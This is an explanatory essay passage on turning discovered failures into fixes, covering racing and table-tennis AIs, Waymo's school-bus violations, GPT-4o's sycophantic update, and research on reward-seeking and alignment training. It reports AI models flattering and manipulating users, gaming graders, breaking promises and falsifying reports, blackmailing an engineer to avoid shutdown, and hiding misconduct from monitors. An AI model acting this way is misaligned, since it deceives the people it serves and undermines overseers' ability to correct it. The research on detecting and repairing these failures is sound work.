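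Some skills also require an opponent's cooperation. To make a slingshot pass, a driver follows closely behind another car on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out and overtakes. If the car in front always keeps right, the program learns to pass only on the left, and a human can foil it by driving on the left. A retired competitive driver helped the researchers pick a few situations that were likely to decide a race on each track. GT Sophy practised many variations of them, with simple controllers steering the other cars along chosen lines. As with KataGo's rings, a person supplied the situations and the program learned how to handle them by trial and error.

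#### Turning stewards' judgments into penalties

Fair driving was harder to teach because no formula defines it. Human judges called stewards review each incident. They accept a little accidental contact and consider context, such as how the contact affected the other car, but the game reports only that two cars touched.

The researchers first tried to calculate who was to blame for a collision, but their attempts to model blame more accurately produced programs that stewards and test drivers found much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues don't explain why, but if a program loses points only for collisions that a formula counts as its fault, training can teach it to cause collisions that the formula doesn't count.

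For the final races, the researchers penalised GT Sophy for every collision, whoever was at fault, and added further penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably condemn, such as hitting another car from behind. This rule is less fair than the stewards' because it punishes a driver for being hit, but it leaves fewer loopholes. When they removed parts of it, the program became notably more aggressive.

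The stewards were also an independent check, because they judged the driving itself rather than the penalty score. In October, on the track with the most incidents, they gave GT Sophy's team two penalties for excessive contact and the human team one penalty and two warnings.

GT Sophy still had weaknesses that an expert could exploit. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, which sometimes left the other driver enough room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, when it could have waited and passed them easily.

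### A robot that learns from its opponents' shots

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot is an arm mounted on rails. It played 29 matches against people it had never faced and won 13 (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024, *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*). It beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the most advanced players.

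Practice on the real robot is slow. In earlier work, a robot had needed six hours of it to learn to rally with one person. The researchers therefore did all the training in simulation, but a simulator can produce countless balls that no one would ever hit in a match. They used people to find out which balls to simulate:

1. They recorded the position, speed and spin of balls from a small amount of play between humans.
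2. They trained the robot's skills in simulation on those balls.
3. They put the trained skills on the real robot and had people play against it.
4. They added the new balls to the collection and trained again.

As the robot improved, people played harder shots, which became training data for the next round. A player who won a point with an awkward ball revealed a failure without having to describe it, much as the professionals did when they bet against Libratus. The correction was also easy to score, since the simulator could check whether the return landed on the far side of the table.

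The final robot had 17 separate skills, four for returning serves and 13 for rallies, and a controller that chose one for each incoming ball. The researchers could add a skill without changing the others, so they did not have to test the old ones again on the real robot. A new skill can still cause trouble if the controller picks it at the wrong time.

Fast balls remained a problem. D'Ambrosio and colleagues could not train a specialist for them, partly because they had too little data and partly because of the hardware. More practice can supply the data, but if the arm can't reach the ball in time, it has to be replaced with a faster one. After every shot, the robot updated its record of which skills were working against its current opponent, but it could only choose among skills it already had.

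These results are more than two years old, and researchers have since tried more complicated robots. *Diff-Muscle* (2026) describes Hitter, a system that lets a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, return several balls in a row. This is a demanding test of movement, but it doesn't show how well the robot would play against someone looking for its weakest shot.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

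Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and must stay stopped while children get on or off. On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a car run by Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on October 17 because of a single media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and concludes that similar incidents had likely happened before.

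Waymo's cars had also been illegally passing school buses in Austin. After the Atlanta case, the Austin school district reviewed video from its bus cameras and found violations that its bus drivers had not reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between August 19 and November 14.

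These finders discovered the failures without having volunteered to test a driverless car. The district had installed its cameras to catch any driver who passed a bus, and it mailed the tickets to Waymo as the registered owner. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo paid every ticket on time while the violations continued. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A fine cannot directly change how a driverless car drives, but once a company changes its software, it can correct thousands of cars within days, which no fine could do for human drivers.

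Waymo explained the cause in a filing on December 10, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the old rule sometimes caused a new error, in which the software calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

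Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while studying a rise in such events. On October 30 the company decided to issue a repair outside its normal schedule, and it installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17.

### Violations after the repair

On November 5, Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer replied that five of the 19 violations had happened after this letter. These five are weak evidence against the repair, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The last of the 19 violations was on November 14, and Waymo did not finish installing the new software until November 17.

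Later violations can't be explained this way. The district had video of another on December 1, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. By mid-January it had counted 24 violations, up from 19 in November, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

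The best documented case is from January 12, 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

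The November repair may have worked here, since the car stopped and apparently waited for an answer. This time the human assistant made the mistake. The two failures look almost identical on video, but correcting the rule about blocking buses could not prevent an assistant from giving a wrong answer.

There may have been other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it recalled, fewer than the 19 violations that Austin alone had filmed. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a period that began three months before the faulty release.

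Austin's numbers are also too small to show how much the repair helped. The first 19 violations occurred over about 12 weeks, or roughly 1.5 a week. The next five occurred over about nine weeks, probably including three weeks of Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. At the old rate, the other six weeks would have produced about nine violations. If the repair had done nothing, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance of five or fewer. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed.

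### How many clean encounters are enough

A repair is hard to test when the failure is rare. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped school buses it meets, and the developer installs a repair. By the 3/n rule, the developer then needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the repair did nothing. If a city's driverless cars together meet 20 stopped school buses a day, this takes 150 school days, most of a school year.

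Even then, the developer has good evidence only that the repair did something. The table shows how often various repairs would pass the test.

| True failure rate after the repair | Chance of 3,000 clean encounters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no improvement) | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

A repair that only halves the failure rate would pass more than a fifth of the time, while one that cuts it by 90% would fail about a quarter of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If there were a single failure in the first 3,000, the repair might still have helped, but the developer would need about 4,750 encounters in total, with no second failure, to show with the same confidence that it had.

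The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and that the software stays the same, but neither is quite true. Three thousand encounters at the same few bus stops provide less evidence than 3,000 spread across several cities. Driverless-car companies also update their software often, and Waymo's fault first appeared after a change to how the software predicted other road users. Strictly, the count should start again after any update that could affect how a car behaves around buses.

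A developer can collect encounters faster by staging them. School Transportation News reports that in early December the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed the test. If the cars met a bus 200 times in those four hours, a failure that happens once in 1,000 encounters had only an 18% chance of appearing. A simulator could run thousands of encounters in the same time, but only of kinds that somebody had thought to build, and before January 12 a tester might not have thought to include an assistant who gives the wrong answer.

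### What a regulator can force

The school district could film violations and send tickets, but it could not make Waymo stop. On November 20 it asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, 2025). Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had repaired the fault and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

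Waymo agreed to the recall but would not suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent updates sufficient. The recall changed nothing in the cars, because Waymo had updated their software more than three weeks before it filed the report. But it put the cause, the repair and the completion date on the public record, so others could compare later incidents with the company's account.

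NHTSA made that comparison in 2026. On November 6 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and has not found that the repair failed.

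That most of the incidents came after the repair is less damning than it sounds, because that period was much longer. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished the repair, and about 36 school weeks passed between the repair and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout both periods, an unchanged weekly rate would put 80% of them after the repair. If the true share was 60%, the weekly rate had fallen by more than half, and the rate per car had fallen further if the number of cars grew. But the law requires every driver to stop for every bus, so a lower rate isn't enough to show that the repair was adequate.

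Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March, a period that includes about 20 school weeks. If Austin and other districts kept checking their video as before, this gap would be good evidence that the later changes worked, because even at the December and January rate, Austin alone would have recorded more than a dozen violations. However, a citation requires someone to film the car and issue a ticket, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a record of how the cars behaved at every school bus they met.

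By late November Waymo had two new faults to repair. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and did not always stay stopped when police used hand signals. The second fault resembles the one with school buses, since the car stops correctly and then moves off too soon, though the causes may differ.

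California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways days before these recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). In a 2026 recall over closed freeway construction zones, Waymo itself restricted freeway driving while it developed a repair, according to an NHTSA notice. Keeping a system out of the situations where it fails takes effect at once, even before anyone understands the cause. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction during school hours, but it had no power to impose one.

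## When no score says what counts as a failure

Texas law specifies when a driver must stop for a school bus, so nobody had to argue about whether Waymo's cars had failed. There is no such rule for much of what people ask language models to do. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether to put £30,000 of savings into a friend's café. The assistant calls the plan brave and inspiring, and the user gives the answer a thumbs-up, so the developer receives positive feedback even if the advice was bad.

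The table shows how the four conditions for turning a found failure into an improvement hold up in four kinds of work.

| | Recognise it | Repeat it | Know the right behaviour | Test it independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The café may fail years later, or succeed by luck | Easy | Depends on the user's money and wishes | Users' approval may be both reward and test |
| Long reports | Takes an expert hours | Partly, since each report has different errors | Clear for facts, less so for emphasis | Reviewers may share blind spots |
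| Character | Shows only over many conversations | As a rate | People like different manners | Testers get used to a manner |
| Ethics | People disagree | Real cases are rare, so developers stage them | Disputed | The model may recognise a staged case |

Reproducing a failure is the smallest of these problems, because a developer can run the same question a thousand times. Judging whether the answers are good is much harder.

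### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as pursuing human approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers.

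OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once. Some score whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

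Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

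which is true whenever w is above one third. If w starts at 0.25 and two separate changes each add 0.06, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Both together put the flattering answer ahead, and training then pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch this. The new version generally did well on prepared test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI measured the trial's success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it had also used in training.

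The one fairly independent check came from experts inside OpenAI, who talk to each new model before launch to get a feel for how it behaves. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people were uneasy about it. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

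OpenAI's decision was hard to get right at the time, because experts' unease can be mistaken. AlphaGo's whole team, for example, was wrongly convinced that the program had misjudged its fifth game against Lee Sedol. But OpenAI had a third option, which was to spend a few days turning the vague unease into a defined kind of failure. It could have used an invariance test from CheckList. A tester could ask the model to judge the café plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. If the model judges the plan much more favourably when it is the user's own, it is flattering the user. The tester can tell this without knowing whether the café is a good investment.

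Ordinary users supplied the missing evidence within two days. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night changed the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a short exposure reached a great many people.

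OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

Long-term satisfaction is a better guide to the quality of advice about a café than a click made ten seconds after reading it, but it takes longer to measure. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it could not have waited to see the café's accounts before making the next one. A user may also stay satisfied with advice that did harm, since few people can tell how their lives would have gone without it.

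### What approval can teach

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had described this danger the year before in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

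A user trial would probably miss such a failure. If manipulation changed every rating by the vulnerable 2% of users from bad to good, overall approval would rise by two percentage points, which a developer would take for a modest improvement. Expert testers would see nothing wrong either, unless they acted like vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues also tried safety training and using another model to screen out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

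These experiments used simulated users and much weaker models than those of 2026, so they show what training on approval can produce but not how often it does. GPT-4o's flattery was easier to catch because it affected so many people that they noticed it almost immediately.

### When people disagree

Developers often replace users' clicks with the judgments of people they pay to compare answers, but these people disagree too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the people who rated answers for one of OpenAI's early chat-style models agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random.

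The right response to the other 27% depends on its cause. If every comparison has a right answer and raters sometimes make mistakes, each rater is right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Adding raters would then solve the problem, because a majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. But if 60% of people want an assistant to say bluntly that the café is a bad idea and 40% want it to ask questions first, a thousand raters will only measure that split more exactly. Whichever approach the developer chooses, many users will report it as a failure.

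Both causes are probably present in most real data. Ribeiro and Lundberg's political statements are a clear example of the second cause, because each side more often rejected the statements its opponents had written for it. A developer who asked only one side would have trained its moderation program on a distorted version of the other side's views.

OpenAI accepts that a single default personality cannot suit everyone, and it responded by letting users choose among several. This works for tone, but it does not settle what to do when a user would choose to be flattered about the café, because that preference is what is in dispute. Someone has to decide whether such an answer is a failure. Before the update, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The flattery got through because the company had no test for that standard,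 not because of disagreement over whether flattery was a failure.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. They then trained the model on human approval and repeated the test. The trained model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

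This makes it risky to use reviewers' verdicts to fix a model. Training discourages the errors reviewers catch and encourages the ones they approve, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that reviewers can't see. A longer deadline would have helped the people in this study, but a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of judgments can't have an expert spend a day on each.

One response is to have a model assist the reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to write criticisms of code. Raters preferred the model's criticisms to human reviewers' 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made in ordinary use. The model also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless. It sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone and found about as many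 real ones.

These results are from 2024, and newer models are surely better critics. But the results concern code, where running the program usually settles whether a disputed bug is real. A critic of a long report on pension policy, for example, can point out that a table contradicts the text, and a reviewer can check that in a minute. The critic is less useful when it shares a bad assumption that the report rests on, which is likely if it learned from similar data to the model that wrote the report.

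Experts can still recognise some kinds of bad work that no program can score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes an evaluation in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor et al. see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap if the supply of clear failures matters, because a developer can score millions of attempts at a coding problem overnight but only a few at a research paper.

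Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the evaluation with better models, so the verdict may change. A rejection also gives little help in fixing the agent. Like the complaint that a program "played badly", it doesn't show which of the hundreds of decisions behind the paper the agent should have made differently.

### Learning to please the grader

In Go, a program that pursues the score does what its developer wants, because it can score only by winning. When a grader stands in for a judgment, a program can pursue the score without doing what its developer wants. For example, a model that tells the truth only when it expects a grader to reward it will get the same marks for honesty as a model that tells the truth in general, so a developer cannot tell from the marks which one it has.

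Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The work was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. It changes what a model believes about its grader and watches whether the model's behaviour changes too:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite. The other authority may be the users or OpenAI's leadership.
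2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, with no mention of the documents.

If f is some behaviour and R is how often a copy shows it, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, other authority doesn't) − R(other authority wants f, grader doesn't)

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 1. The second authority is necessary because models in early experiments that read about only one authority's wishes tended to assume that the others wanted the same. The researchers put the information into training documents because a model that reads it in its instructions may suspect a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's, reasoning that graders would reward this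 choice.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only to improve ability, with no safety training. They began with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

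The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
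| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

These rates don't describe OpenAI's released models, which get safety training. The trend was also weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, where some comparisons showed no clear rise. Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three models, each to please a known authority. The method correctly identified the models that pleased the grader and the leadership, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the third model favoured users over the grader. They attribute this to the third model's training, which had not fully worked.

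The late version mostly kept its word when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so the 9% could be read as good news. A reward-seeking model behaves well if the grader is right and the model expects to be graded. But reward-seeking can also make it hard to tell whether training on a found failure has worked. Suppose a red-teamer catches a model lying about a deadline, and the developer penalises such lies in training. The model may learn to be honest, or it may learn that the grader now checks deadlines. It would pass a replay test in either case, and in the second it may even pass a search by new red-teamers if it can tell that they are testing it.

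Training a model on graders it can cheat seems to make it favour the grader more. On one coding choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for an open OpenAI model and 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. This is a good reason to close loopholes before training, as Sony's researchers did when they replaced their formula for blame with a penalty for every collision, and as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-Red no reward for invalid attacks.

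### Writing the standard down

People who think the method can still work start by breaking a vague judgment into questions that are easier to answer. With a rubric for the café example, raters might check whether the assistant mentioned that many cafés fail, whether it asked what the savings were for, and whether its verdict changed when the plan belonged to a stranger. Two raters who disagree about whether an answer was "good" may well agree on all three.

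Once a failure has a benchmark, finding a fix can become fairly routine. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten such failures, including sycophancy and deception. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to raise the benchmark scores without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

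Eight hours is a short time for research, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a good team could do in a month. The results on unused tests matter more, because they suggest that the agents had reduced the failures themselves, not just raised the scores. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that people had already described and learned to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI had not reached that stage. Its experts had noticed something odd, but nobody had yet written a question that would have exposed it.

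A model can exploit a rubric just as it can exploit any other grader. If the developer rewards the model for mentioning that many cafés fail, the model will mention it, perhaps in a final sentence after three paragraphs of praise. The rubric's author can add a question about emphasis, but the model may then find another way to satisfy the rubric. Attack and repair alternate as they do in Go, except that no final score shows who is ahead. It helps to reserve some questions for testing only.

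### Training on reasons

An experiment at Anthropic gives the best evidence about whether such repairs can work beyond the cases that prompted them. Some of its Claude 4 models had behaved very badly in staged dilemmas. In one, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to repair this behavior.

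The researchers first tried the obvious kind of data. They had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas and trained on the answers in which the model did nothing wrong. In another version, they added instructions that led the model to explain its values as it declined, then removed the instructions before training. In the last kind of data, a user faces the dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around a rule, and the model only gives advice. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why.

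| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Bad behaviour in three staged dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines and explains | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action removed only a third of the problem, while training on examples that included the reasons removed most of it. A developer who saw only this test might have stopped at the fourth row. But in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce bad behaviour overall, and the model trained on advice did best.

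Anthropic had seen the same thing in a product. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider direct training suitable for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, but risky for a broad one. The training removes the symptom that the developer can measure but leaves its cause in place, so the model stays much the same while the test becomes worse at detecting the fault.

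When the researchers trained on the advice without first having Claude rewrite the answers to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The benefit seems to have come from carefully argued answers that followed a written standard. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

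Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a set of written principles before ordinary training in good behaviour. Two models with identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents covered. An example of a correct answer fits many rules, just as a collection of attacks in capital letters fits the rule "ignore capitals". A document that states the intended rule may make that rule easier to learn than the others.

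These results may not generalize. The experiments used older and smaller Claude models. Claude wrote and corrected the training data, and the audit was also automated, so the evaluation was less independent than a game's final score. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, the tendency Højmark and colleagues measured. They also say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm.

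Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the most direct repair also failed to generalize, but it suggests that training on reasons has not solved the problem in Anthropic's current models. Lindsey mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

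Lindsey's team studies the numbers inside a model as it works, and much of this research now aims to catch misconduct that the model's written answers and reasoning don't reveal. This could supply the independent test that advice, character and ethics lack. There is already some evidence that it can detect things a grader would miss. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor the model's own reasoning mentioned one. The need for such a test is also growing because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. The test would stay independent only as long as developers did not also use it as a reward, because a model rewarded for passing could learn to hide misconduct from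 this test too.
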